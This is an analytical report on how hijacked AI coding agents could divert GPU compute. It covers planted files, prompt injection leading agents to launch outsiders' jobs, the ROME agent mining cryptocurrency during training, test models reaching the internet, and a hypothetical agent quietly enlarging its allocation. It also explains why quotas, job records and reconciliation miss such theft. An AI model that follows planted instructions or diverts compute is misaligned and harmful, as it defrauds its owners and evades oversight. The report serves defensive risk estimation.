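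In 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP targeted coding assistants on a larger scale. In March it tampered with LiteLLM, the gateway software that also ran on the machine in Darktrace's case. It has since spread malicious code through several public libraries where developers download software. From April it used malware called DUSTMAKER, which plants files where coding assistants will read them as part of a developer's project. The group sells the data it steals or works with ransomware and extortion gangs, according to The Hacker News.

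The TeamPCP attacks show that criminals now plant material for agents to read, as participants did in the contest. It is unclear how many assistants acted on the planted files. The assistants' actions are also hard to separate from the malware's own, since both searched the same machines for the same credentials.

None of these reports describes an agent running an outsider's jobs on its owner's processors. Diverting a large amount of compute this way would require an agent with access to a large allocation or quota, instructions it followed for hours or days, and an owner who did not intervene. In the published cases from 2025 and 2026, agents did short searches.

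Thieves may prefer copying a hijacked agent's credentials to directing it to run jobs, because copying them is usually a safer way to get compute. The agent can stop following the thief's instructions when its task changes or its owner closes the session, but a stolen key works from the thief's own computer until someone cancels it. The thief can also sell the key.

Some compute thefts that began with a hijacked agent may already be in the record as credential thefts. If an attacker hijacks an agent, copies a cloud key and uses the key a month later to rent GPUs, the victim's investigators will probably describe the incident as a stolen credential. The April theft of GPU time began with an exposed token, and neither published account explains how the token became exposed, though nothing suggests that an agent leaked it.

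The absence of a known case is still some evidence that large diversions through hijacked agents have been rare. Mining tends to be detected, as it was with ROME, because the miner has to keep contacting outside computers. The absence of a known case is much weaker evidence about other uses of stolen compute. A hijacked agent that submitted someone else's training job to its owner's cluster could use data already stored there and would not need to contact a mining pool. A firewall like Alibaba's might have nothing to flag until someone tried to copy the finished model out of the cluster.

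## How long compute theft goes unnoticed

How much compute a hijacked agent could steal depends heavily on how long it runs before someone stops it. No large theft of this kind is publicly known, so the best guide is how long other compute thefts lasted. Some ended within about a day, others lasted months, and a few campaigns against many victims continued for more than a year. The dates are often rough, and several victims never published any.

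### Four parts of the delay

The time between a thief's entry and the end of the theft has four parts. Preparation runs from entry to the first misuse of the processors. The detection lag runs from the first misuse until the owner notices something wrong. Diagnosis lasts from then until the owner correctly understands what is happening, and shutdown lasts until the thief's last job stops. If the thief uses processors at a steady rate:

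stolen compute = rate × (detection lag + diagnosis + shutdown)

The formula leaves out preparation time because the thief is not yet using the processors. In the AWS campaign of November 2025, preparation took no more than ten minutes. At Digital River, ten months passed between the employee's resignation and the first mining, but those months added nothing to the bill. A long preparation gives the owner a chance to catch an intruder before any loss. A hijacked agent may need almost no preparation, because it already has permission to run jobs.

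The University of Bath's records from May 2020 are precise enough to time the other three parts separately. Davenport's team dated the start of the attack on its cluster, Balena, to 3 May. The outside warning arrived almost nine days later, late on 11 May. The administrator took another 39 hours to conclude that intruders had compromised the machine, and 47 minutes later told users it was offline.

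Nobody has shown that the intruders ran heavy calculations at Bath, but an intruder who used a steady 5 per cent of Balena from the start of 3 May would have taken about 32,300 core-hours before the warning, 5,900 during diagnosis and 120 during shutdown. Better monitoring would have reduced the loss before the warning, but not necessarily the loss during diagnosis.

When the agent ROME mined during its training, staff probably took longer to trace the suspicious traffic to the agent than to detect it. *Let It Flow* recounts that the firewall's alerts led to an urgent team meeting early one morning. Firewalls check traffic as it passes, so the first alert probably came soon after the suspicious traffic began. But the violations recurred over several training runs before staff connected them with the agent. The team published no dates, so the delay could have been days or weeks, and GPUs may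 have been mining for part of that time.

Charles Parks's cloud providers were also slow to recognize the theft, although they questioned his usage and unpaid bills while it was happening. In another case of errant agents, models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet on 8 July 2026, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert that led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests came on 19 July.

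An owner can limit the loss by acting before the diagnosis is complete. Edinburgh closed ARCHER on 11 May 2020 and reopened it ten days later, although ARCHER's *SP Report 2Q2020* (2020) describes the root-cause analysis as still under way.

Closing a machine to users does not always stop a theft, however. When Edinburgh locked everyone out, it let running and queued jobs continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). Isambard's queue also kept running after that machine went offline, according to HPC-UK's notes. Any jobs a thief had already queued at either centre could have kept using processors after the thief lost access.

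### The known cases

The table gives the best available dates for each case. Most run from the first misuse to the end of the theft, so detection may have taken less time. Where a source names only months, the range allows for a start or end on any day of those months. For example, Digital River's "December 2020 to May 2021" could mean anything from 121 to 182 days.

| Case | Dates | Lag | Who noticed | How sure the dates are |
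|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | May to September 2017 | 3–5 months | The nuclear centre | Fair: court materials, months only |
| CSIRO | Early 2018 | Just over a month | CSIRO | Fair: a criminal case, but no exact days |
| Freiburg | 9 January to about 11 May 2020 | Up to 4 months, from entry | Not published | Poor: the operators said the attacks might date from January |
| Bath | 3 to 13 May 2020 | About 10 days, from entry | Another centre's warning, then Bath's staff | End exact, start reconstructed |
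| NSF centres | Not published | Unknown | Staff at one centre, who warned the others | No dates |
| Harvard | Ended February 2014 | Unknown | Not published | No start date |
| Digital River | December 2020 to May 2021 | 4–6 months | Not published | Fair: a guilty plea, months only |
| Parks | January to August 2021 | 6–8 months | The two providers | Fair: a guilty plea, months only |
| Ukrainian arrest | 2021 to about January 2023 | 1–2 years for the whole operation | A cloud provider | Poor: an alleged start, year only |
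| ShadowRay, first campaign | September 2023 to March 2024 | 5–7 months for the whole campaign | Oligo | Fair: months only |
| ShadowRay, second campaign | September 2024 to November 2025 | Up to 14 months for the whole campaign | Oligo | Poor: the start is a possibility |
| AWS campaign | From 2 November 2025 | Not published | AWS | Start exact, no end date |
| Darktrace's customer | 12 June 2026 | Probably less than a day | Darktrace | Fair: network records, but no logs from the machine |
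| ROME | Not published | Quick alarm, slow diagnosis | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | No dates |

The longest lags in the table describe campaigns, which can last much longer than the theft from any one victim. A fourteen-month campaign could include a theft that lasted a week. The man arrested in Ukraine allegedly used more than 1,500 accounts, and many of the thefts may have been short. It is also unknown how long mining lasted on any one ShadowRay cluster.

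Insiders and intruders were also discovered by different parties. At Sarov, CSIRO and the first NSF centre, the organisation that owned the machines found the misuse. Outsiders alerted Bath and Edinburgh, and a security company found the open console that had let miners into Tesla's cloud account. Intruders tend to attack many places, so one victim or researcher can warn the rest. When someone mines only on their employer's machines, there is no other victim to warn the employer. The NSF researcher mined at several institutions, and two of them found it only after the first had alerted them.

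### General figures for intrusions

In the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated during 2025, the median dwell time, from break-in to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 9 days when the victim noticed the intrusion and 25 when an outside party did, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

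Victims were the first to notice in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, attackers announced themselves 44 per cent of the time because they wanted a payment. A compute thief has no such reason to get in touch. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims were the first to notice in about 60 per cent and outsiders told them in about 40 per cent.

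These figures are a poor guide to compute theft, partly because dwell time includes preparation. The Digital River employee kept his access for about 15 months after he resigned but mined for only four to six. When an insider mines on an authorised account, there is no break-in from which to count dwell time.

Mandiant also investigates a different mix of cases. Data theft occurred in 40 per cent of its investigations and ransomware in 13 per cent, according to CSO Online. A company with an unexplained cloud bill of $3,000 is unlikely to hire an incident response firm, so small compute thefts would rarely enter the data. Compute theft can also slow jobs and raise bills, which copying files does not, so an owner may notice it sooner. But a thief's job that resembles the owner's usual work could run unnoticed for much longer than 14 days.

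The nearest parallel to a hijacked agent in Mandiant's data may be North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Like the agent, they use valid accounts and have an ordinary reason to log in. Mandiant puts their median dwell time at 122 days, the same as for espionage. These workers did not set out to steal processor time, so the figure is weak evidence about compute theft, but it suggests that an outsider with a legitimate role can go unnoticed for months.

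A median can also be misleading about losses. Suppose ten thieves use processors at the same rate, and nine go unnoticed for 9 days each while the tenth goes unnoticed for 393. That is the average for intrusions with one kind of espionage malware that Mandiant tracks. The median is 9 days, but the tenth thief takes 83 per cent of the stolen compute. An owner who plans around a typical theft could therefore miss most of the risk.

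### Why the recorded lags may be wrong

All of these lags come from thefts that someone eventually noticed. If half of all thefts were noticed within ten days and the other half never were, the public record would show only lags of ten days or less. Fuller reporting by victims would not fix this, because victims cannot report thefts they have not noticed.

The insider cases also suggest that heavy processor use is easier to detect than light use. CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, describes cryptomining that crashed systems and applications and left some companies unable to operate for days or weeks.

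According to SecurityWeek, the attackers in the May 2020 incidents that EGI analysed mined cryptocurrency on some machines and used others to relay traffic. Relaying takes little processor time, so a centre that found only the mining could have concluded that the intrusion was newer and smaller than it was.

The start dates are uncertain because investigators reconstruct them from whatever evidence survives. Bath's attack period, 3 to 15 May, ended two days after staff took the machine offline. The team used the period to decide whose passwords to change, so they had reason to set it wide, and the start date may also include a safety margin. If so, the attack began less than ten days before the machine went offline.

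Missing logs are more likely to make a theft look too short than too long. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its figures, Kutscher (2026) warns that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days can hide how an intruder first got in. If a theft began 200 days before its discovery and the logs cover only the last 90, an investigator could date the start 110 days too late. Criminal cases may also understate how long a theft lasted if prosecutors charge only the months they can prove.

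The published lags are probably too short to represent compute theft in general. Errors in individual start dates could make a lag either too long or too short, but the thefts missing from the table almost certainly include some that lasted longer than any in it.

### Low, middle and high lags

To estimate losses, we need the total lag, which is the detection lag plus the time taken to diagnose the theft and shut it down. The values below are rough choices based on a handful of cases, not the limits of a statistical range.

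| Where | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | 10 days (Bath) | 1 month (CSIRO) | 5 months (Sarov) |
| Cloud account | 1 day (Darktrace's customer) | 5 months (Digital River) | 8 months (Parks) |

The CSIRO case is the best reference point for clusters because the mining was confirmed and the case reached a criminal court. Bath's ten days are counted from the suspected start of the attack, so they include any preparation. The high value is the longest period consistent with Sarov's dates. Freiburg's four months would support a value that high only if the intruders began misusing processors soon after they got in.

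The low value for cloud accounts assumes that someone is watching the network, as Darktrace was. A customer who relies on AWS's budget alerts may notice a theft nearly as soon, despite the delay in billing data, if it is large enough to pass the alert threshold quickly. Without an alert, the customer may learn of the theft only from the next invoice.

The middle value for cloud accounts is the least reliable of the six. No cloud theft in the table has a known lag between one day and four months, though there have surely been many such thefts. Five months is plausible for a theft like Digital River's, which cost about $250 a day and could have looked like ordinary growth in a large company's bill. A few weeks is more plausible for a small company whose costs jump from $96 to $9,600 a day.

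A large theft can still last a long time if the thief has a believable explanation. Parks took about $14,400 of computing a day for up to eight months. His case supports the high value even though he opened the accounts himself. The second ShadowRay campaign might justify an even higher value, but its fourteen months are the length of the whole campaign, not of the theft from any single victim.

A hijacked agent on a research cluster would probably last longer than the ten-day intrusion at Bath if it ran jobs that resembled its owner's work. Bath acted after a warning that began with another victim. If an outsider hijacked many groups' agents through the same poisoned package, one group's discovery could likewise alert the others. But an agent hijacked on its own could keep running until its owner or the centre's staff questioned the jobs.

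## Estimating how much compute a hijacked agent could divert

An operator can put an upper limit on what one hijacked agent could take. The limit depends on how much the account may spend, how many GPUs it can use, what share of them the thief diverts and how long the theft lasts:

diverted GPU-hours = the smaller of the remaining budget and (GPUs the agent's account can command × share diverted × hours until stopped)

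*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on research clusters, points out that a hijacked agent runs with its user's permissions. The formula therefore uses the account's GPUs. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can use an organisation's GPU to test official code. An outsider induces it to train the outsider's model on that GPU. An agent may refuse to hand over access to a GPU but continue to use it for someone else.

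| Input | On a research cluster | In a cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget | The project's allocation minus its use so far, from the scheduler's accounts | The spending cap, if one exists and covers GPU machines; otherwise unlimited |
| GPUs the account can command | The scheduler's limit for the user or project | The GPU quotas, added up over all regions |
| Share diverted | An assumption | An assumption |
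| Hours until stopped | Past incidents, or a timed drill | The delay in billing alerts plus the time staff take to respond |

AWS sets its quotas in virtual processors, so its customers have to convert them to GPUs. The share of compute a thief would divert is harder to estimate, because logs can't show it before a theft happens. Assuming 100 per cent gives the most a thief could take. A lower assumption has to be justified, for example on the grounds that the owner would quickly notice if all legitimate work stopped.

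### Converting GPU-hours to FLOP and dollars

The estimates below use the earlier figure of about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. This assumes that an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak of roughly 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion, but that figure relies on a shortcut that skips some of the calculations.

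Real training runs have used between a fifth and just over half of the H100's peak. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 per cent, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 19 to 21 per cent for Turkish legal models trained on the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 per cent. One GPU-hour therefore provided between 0.7 × 10¹⁸ and 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The most direct check comes from *Neurograf v1* (2026), whose five Romanian language models took 5,682 H100-hours and 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. That is 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, about a tenth more than the assumption.

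Newer chips have much higher peak speeds, but developers may achieve a smaller share of them. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection achieved about 21 per cent of the NVIDIA B300's peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second. That is 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, only 18 per cent more than the figure assumed for the H100. NVIDIA gives a peak of 4,000 trillion for Rubin, its newest GPU. At 40 per cent of that peak, a Rubin would provide 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, four times the H100 figure, but at 21 per cent it would provide only about twice the H100 figure. An operator with new chips should therefore measure what its own jobs achieve. These are all 16-bit figures. The H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so a thief who trains in 8-bit could get more from each hour.

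EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026 and renting a B300 cost $10.85. Prices vary a good deal between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100 at $2.74 in mid-October in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists that month and found that AWS charged $6.88 per H100-hour for machines rented on demand. The bill for a hijacked AWS account could therefore be more than twice the market value of the computing.

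### Three invented cases

These cases assume H100s and a budget too large to limit the theft. The costs use the $2.95 market price, except in the cloud case, which uses AWS's $6.88.

| Case | Calculation | GPU-hours | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research group with 64 GPUs, half diverted for 14 days | 64 × 0.5 × 336 | 10,752 | 1.5 × 10²² | $31,700 |
| A cloud account with 256 GPUs, all diverted for 12 hours | 256 × 1 × 12 | 3,072 | 4.4 × 10²¹ | $21,100 |
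| A 10,000-GPU cluster, 5% diverted for 30 days | 10,000 × 0.05 × 720 | 360,000 | 5.2 × 10²³ | $1,062,000 |

The research group would lose half its usual GPUs for two weeks. That is enough computing to train the Neurograf models almost twice, and about two-thirds of the 15,632 GPU-hours that *Deep Ignorance* reports for a training run. Members of the group might complain about slow jobs long before anyone suspected theft.

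The cloud theft costs the customer about $1,760 an hour. It lasts twelve hours, about the longest AWS usually goes between updates to its billing data, so the customer might get no warning until the theft is over. The thief takes less than a third as many GPU-hours as in the first case, but the customer's cost is two-thirds as high because AWS charges more per GPU-hour.

The third case is the largest by far, even though the thief takes the smallest share. Reflection used a cluster of this size, about 10,500 GPUs, for four weeks in one stage of training Beam. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training a language model took about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on the A100, an older and slower chip, at an estimated cost of €500,000. The thief in the third case could do that much computing and still have plenty of GPU time left over. A month-long training run that lost 5 per cent of its GPUs would finish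 about a day and a half late, which staff might blame on faulty hardware.

### What changes the answer

A budget can matter more than the number of GPUs. If the research group had only 5,000 GPU-hours left in its allocation, and the centre enforced the limit, the loss would fall from 10,752 GPU-hours to at most 5,000, or about $14,750. The thief would reach that limit after six and a half days, so stopping the theft on day seven instead of day fourteen would not reduce the loss.

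Even 5,000 GPU-hours is too high an estimate if the group keeps working. Its own jobs draw on the same allocation, so with all 64 GPUs busy the 5,000 hours would run out in just over three days, and the thief would get half of them. The group would then find its allocation empty much earlier than planned, so a strict limit can expose a theft as well as restrict it.

When no budget applies, the loss is proportional to each of the other inputs. In the first case, halving the lag halves the loss to 5,376 GPU-hours, and stopping the theft after one day reduces it to 768. In the third case, the lags estimated for research clusters range from ten days to five months, which puts the loss between 120,000 and 1.8 million GPU-hours.

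Combining the highest plausible value of every input gives implausible estimates, however, because larger thefts tend to be easier to notice. If the 256-GPU cloud theft lasted five months, as the Digital River mining may have done, it would take more than 900,000 GPU-hours and cost about $6.3 million. But the cloud customer would be losing about $42,000 a day, compared with about $250 a day for Digital River. An operator should therefore assume a shorter detection lag for a larger theft.

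### Incidents per year

The expected annual loss is the loss from one incident multiplied by the number of incidents a year. The number of incidents is the weakest input. It depends on how many instructions attackers plant, how often those instructions succeed, and how often the attackers then use the GPUs instead of, for example, copying passwords. Nobody has measured that last factor.

The table shows the effect on the 64-GPU research group. The success rates are the lowest and highest from the public hijacking contest, and the other two inputs are guesses.

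| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 250 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successful hijackings that divert GPUs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Incidents a year | 0.000005 | 2.1 |
| Expected loss a year | 0.05 GPU-hours | 22,800 GPU-hours |

The high estimate is more than 400,000 times the low one. By comparison, the loss varies by a factor of 15 across the range of lags for research clusters.

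The lack of any publicly known large diversion does little to narrow this range. If 10,000 accounts had each given an agent access to GPUs for a year, and every large diversion had become public, zero known cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 accounts a year. If only one diversion in fifty became public, the true rate could be as high as 150 in 10,000. Nobody has published the number of such accounts or the share of diversions that become public.

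An operator can avoid guessing the rate of theft by working out how often a theft would have to happen to justify the cost of preventing it. A safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would pay for itself in the first case if it prevented one theft every three years. In the third case, preventing one theft a century would be enough, so the owner of the large cluster can justify the safeguard even if they believe a theft is very unlikely.

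### Two readings of the risk

One reading of the record is that quotas and conspicuous bills will keep most thefts small. The computing that the Digital River thief took each day was worth only enough to rent three or four H100s around the clock today. An account with a low GPU quota can't supply much more, and a thief with a large quota soon runs up a bill that someone will question. On this view, a thief usually gets few GPUs and little time before someone intervenes, and is especially unlikely to get both many GPUs and a long time to use them.

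One could instead expect agents to break the pattern of past intrusions, because they have broad access and can work across many accounts faster than people can. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, describes a hypothetical agent at a leading AI laboratory that submits legitimate-looking requests for more computing. Its allocation grows for several weeks before researchers notice. That agent misbehaves on its own, but a hijacked agent could make the same requests.

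If such requests succeed, the budget and the number of GPUs are no longer fixed. An agent that diverted 64 GPUs for four weeks would take about 43,000 GPU-hours. If the owner doubled its GPU limit at the start of each following week, it would take about 161,000. Charles Parks's cloud providers allegedly approved such increases for him. At today's price, the $3.5 million of computing he took is equivalent to renting about 1.2 million H100-hours, more than three times the loss in the third case.

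The number of incidents is also in dispute. A person who steals accounts has to handle them one by one or write a script, whereas agents have already collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Hijackings could multiply similarly through shared software. If one poisoned package hijacked the agents of 100 research groups, and each lost as much as the group in the first case, the total would be about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though no group would lose more than $32,000.

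That total would be most useful to thieves whose work divides easily into small jobs, such as mining cryptocurrency or answering separate queries to a model. It would be much less useful for training one large model, because the GPUs would be scattered over 100 sites.

The first reading is better supported for ordinary accounts, where limits are low and someone pays the bill. It is much weaker for large AI clusters, whose owners have paid for the GPUs whether or not a thief uses them. Tom's Hardware notes that ROME mined on GPUs its developers had already provisioned. A quota on new rentals would therefore not have blocked it.

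Smaller cloud companies may be a weak point between these two extremes. According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has warned that "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, have poor security and could become targets for rogue agents trying to copy themselves. This is an expert's opinion about rogue agents, not evidence that hijacked agents have stolen GPU time. But if he is right, a provider's own limits may offer less protection than assumed in the first reading.

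### Where the estimate goes wrong

A quota may allow more GPUs than the provider has available. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also by SemiAnalysis, reports that the shortage extended to every type of GPU and that customers were refusing to give up the machines they had. If the thief in the cloud case had found only 40 GPUs available, the loss would have been 480 GPU-hours instead of 3,072.

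The shortage has since eased, at least in part. On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of GPUs. An account's exposure can therefore rise within months even if its quota stays the same. A shortage also does little to protect GPUs the owner is already renting, and it makes them more attractive to steal.

An operator can overcount the GPUs that hijacked agents could divert if the agents share an account, or undercount them if one agent holds keys to several accounts. If three agents use one account with a limit of 64 GPUs, assessing each agent separately and adding the results gives 192 GPUs, three times the true number. An operator who counts only one account would underestimate a researcher's agent that has access to 64 GPUs at each of three centres and could command 192. The operator needs to list the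 accounts that each agent can reach and count each account's limit once.

Past mining cases are also an unreliable guide to the theft of compute for AI, because stolen AI jobs would be harder to tell from an AI cluster's ordinary work. A detection lag taken from the mining cases could be far too short for such thefts, and the estimated loss would be too low by the same proportion.

The conversion to FLOP may instead overstate the thief's gain. It assumes that a thief uses the chips as efficiently as the developers of Llama 3.1, who controlled their own cluster and could tune their software to it. A thief working through someone else's agent may have only a few scattered GPUs and jobs that stop without warning. At the 20 per cent utilisation that legitimate users achieved on MareNostrum 5, the research group's 10,752 lost GPU-hours would give the thief about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the figure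 in the table, although the group would still lose the same number of hours.

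## Accounting controls and job monitoring

In August 1986 a 75-cent accounting error exposed an intruder at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California. Someone had created a user account without a billing address, so the laboratory's own accounting program could not balance its books (Stoll 1988, *Stalking the Wily Hacker*). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* gives the amount and quotes Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who investigated the error: "If it had been $1,000 off, I wouldn't have thought anything of it."

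Staff removed the account, but then noticed someone with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records. They decided to watch the intruder instead of shutting him out. Printers attached to the incoming lines recorded every keystroke, and even an intruder with full control of the computers could not see or alter the printouts. Over ten months, the man they were watching attacked about 450 computers, many of them military, and got into more than 30. Stoll put the intruder's liability for computing time, network time and tracking costs at over $100,000.

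Owners can detect stolen compute the same way, by keeping two independent records of use and investigating even small discrepancies. But the Berkeley intruder was discovered because someone had set up an account incorrectly. A hijacked agent runs under an account that somebody set up properly and pays for, so the two records may agree. Owners therefore also need controls that limit what an agent can use and help them see what it is doing.

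### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

If each agent had its own account, staff could see which jobs it submitted, give it a lower limit than its owner's and shut it off without locking the owner out. On many systems, including LUMI, agents instead use their owners' accounts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the scheduler records every job an agent submits as the user's job.

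Centres can therefore only estimate how much compute agents use. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs for 26 days in July and August 2026. Agents and people shared accounts, so the researchers had to check whether a known coding agent had started each program on the login nodes. Users who ran agents were 19.5 per cent of those observed and used 42.7 per cent of GPU-hours.

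There is a reasonable case for tying an agent to its user. On the platform in *PegasusAI Studio*, no agent has a privilege that its user lacks, nobody shares a credential, and it is always clear who is responsible. A separate account for the agent can end up with no owner if a student leaves and the agent keeps running. The University of Maine's *HPC Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to work under their own names but in some cases allows accounts that belong to no individual. A centre could get most of the benefits of both approaches by giving each agent its own account linked to a named owner, though researchers would have more accounts to manage and would have to share files between them. A separate account also doesn't help if the user starts the agent from their own login, and it can't show whether the agent is still doing what its owner asked.

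Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a copied key. If a key gives access to 64 GPUs and expires after 12 hours, and the system then stops any jobs started with it, a thief can use at most 768 GPU-hours. If the key lasts 90 days, the maximum is 138,240 GPU-hours. Expiry would also have helped at Digital River, where a former employee kept his access.

Removing unused accounts takes even less effort, and Stoll argues that it harms nobody. The Berkeley intruder seemed to prefer stealing existing, unused accounts to creating new ones. Afterwards the laboratory deleted its expired accounts, abolished shared ones and made passwords expire.

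Short-lived credentials inconvenience researchers. A job may wait in the queue for days and then run for a week, and a workflow that has to submit its next step overnight will stop if its credential has expired. They also do little against a hijacked agent that is still running, because the system keeps renewing the credential for the agent's legitimate work.

### Quotas, spending caps and approval

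A low default quota limits how fast a thief can use processors, though it does not detect theft. If a research group with 64 GPUs let its agent use only eight, the most an outsider could divert in 14 days would fall from 21,504 GPU-hours to 2,688. However, a researcher who needs 32 GPUs for an experiment would have to wait until someone raised the limit.

Quotas fail mainly because they rise. Some rise automatically, as at AWS, and others rise because a provider believes a customer's story, as Charles Parks's providers allegedly did. People also raise a limit for one experiment and forget to lower it. Setting the increase to expire with the experiment would avoid that.

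A spending cap limits total compute use. A strictly enforced allocation already does this on a cluster, but many cloud customers have only a budget alert, which does not stop spending by itself.

Spending can far exceed a cap when billing data arrive late. In the earlier example, a stolen cloud account costs $1,760 an hour, so a $10,000 cap should stop the theft in less than six hours. If the cap acts on data that are 12 hours old, as AWS's can be, the bill could reach about $31,000 before the cap takes effect.

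A cap also applies equally to a thief's jobs and the owner's. It may halt the owner's training run two days before the end, and a thief can steal a lot of compute without reaching it. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) recommends limits that would keep a redirected agent from using too much of its user's allocation. For instance, a project with 100,000 GPU-hours could give its agent 5,000 and add more on request. If the agent used up its share, the owner's other work would continue.

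Human approval can stop a large theft before it starts. Under the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, safeguards written only into an agent's prompt do not count as human oversight. This rule is sensible because hijacking works by getting an agent to ignore its instructions.

Requiring approval for every job would remove much of the reason for using an agent. At Harvard, Zheng and colleagues found that the median job submitted by an agent ran for 193 seconds, so a one-minute review would take almost a third as long as the job itself. An overnight wait for approval would eliminate the agents' speed advantage, since they took a median of 16.3 minutes to inspect a job, edit their work and submit another, compared with 30.1 minutes for people.

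Approval therefore makes more sense for large requests, such as those above 100 GPU-hours, as long as the centre also counts the agent's running total. It fails when people approve requests out of habit or rely on the agent's account of a job's purpose, which may hide a hijacking. Approvers should see the job script and the scheduler's figure for the GPUs requested, though they may still not recognise the program.

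### What job records leave out

The scheduler's record of each job normally includes the account, the start and end times, the processors used and a job name. Staff can use this record to find the heaviest users, and account owners can use it to spot jobs they did not expect. The scheduler creates the basic record automatically, so it requires no work from researchers. More detailed monitoring takes storage and may reveal unpublished work to the centre's staff.

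Someone also has to read the records. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that some centres use scripts to notify users of faulty jobs, but staff at many of the participating centres still checked the data for problems by hand.

The main gap in these records is that they don't show a job's purpose. Li gives the example of a user who belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job failed in the first. Someone has planted instructions in the failed job's log that lead the agent to launch an unrelated job. The user is allowed to submit that job, so the scheduler records it as the user's ordinary activity. Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent" and argues that passwords, file permissions, quotas and job accounting all miss it because they cover what an account may do, not what a particular task requires. A log of the agent's actions also doesn't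 show whether an action came from the user's request or from the planted text.

*Attestation is All You Need* makes the same criticism of current practice, but neither work measures how often that practice fails on real clusters. Li's is a position paper, and its proposed set of tests, TaskBound, was still under development in July 2026.

One remedy is for the agent's software to record the user's request and link every job to it. An entry might read "find out why Tuesday's simulation failed; use at most two GPU-hours", and a week-long job on 16 GPUs would clearly not fit that request. But research requests are often less specific. If the request is to improve a model, hundreds of different jobs could be legitimate, and Li leaves open how users should define exploratory tasks.

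### A monthly reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of use to find use that nobody has accounted for. Here is an invented example for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs over a 30-day month.

| | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supply (1,000 GPUs × 720 hours) | 720,000 | 100% |
| Used by recorded jobs | 655,000 | 91.0% |
| Measured as idle | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Unexplained | 15,000 | 2.1% |

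The unexplained time is equivalent to about 21 GPUs running all month and would cost about $44,000 at the market price of $2.95 per GPU-hour. Much of it may have an innocent explanation. If 50 GPUs were out of service for two days, that would account for 2,400 GPU-hours. A job that ran on 100 GPUs for the last five days of the month, but that the scheduler charged to the next month, would account for another 12,000. Only 600 GPU-hours would then need further investigation.

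Staff have to measure idle time separately. If they subtract the job hours from the supply and call the remainder idle, the gap will always be zero. At Harvard, jobs used 724,120 GPU-hours in 26 days, or about 58 per cent of what 2,000 GPUs could have supplied. If staff assumed that the other 520,000 or so GPU-hours were idle, they could miss a very large theft.

This measurement is practical on real clusters. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) collected power and activity readings every second on a large academic AI cluster and matched them to the scheduler's records by time and GPU. The study was about energy use, but the same data could reveal a GPU that is working hard when no recorded job is using it.

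Matching the two records requires accurate clocks. Stoll found that the laboratory's accounting files were misleading because the system clocks had drifted by several minutes, and that the clock behind its network records was off by several hours. A five-minute error would exceed the median length of an agent job at Harvard, so staff could easily match a GPU's activity to the wrong job.

A shorter reconciliation period makes small thefts easier to see. If someone used 64 GPUs outside the scheduler for one day, the 1,536 stolen GPU-hours would be 0.2 per cent of the month's supply but 6.4 per cent of that day's. Daily reconciliation could also reveal the theft weeks earlier. It adds almost no work for researchers, though staff have to set it up and explain the gaps.

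Reconciliation can still fail if the normal gap varies enough to hide a theft. It also fails if an intruder can change both records. The Berkeley intruder tried to modify the accounting records but could not change the printouts, which is a good reason to store the second record on a separate system.

### Why a hijacked agent leaves no gap

Suppose a hijacked agent on the same cluster submits an outsider's jobs through the scheduler and uses 10,000 GPU-hours that would otherwise have been idle. Recorded jobs rise to 665,000 GPU-hours, idle time falls to 40,000, and the unexplained amount stays at 15,000. If the agent's jobs displace other people's work instead, none of these figures changes.

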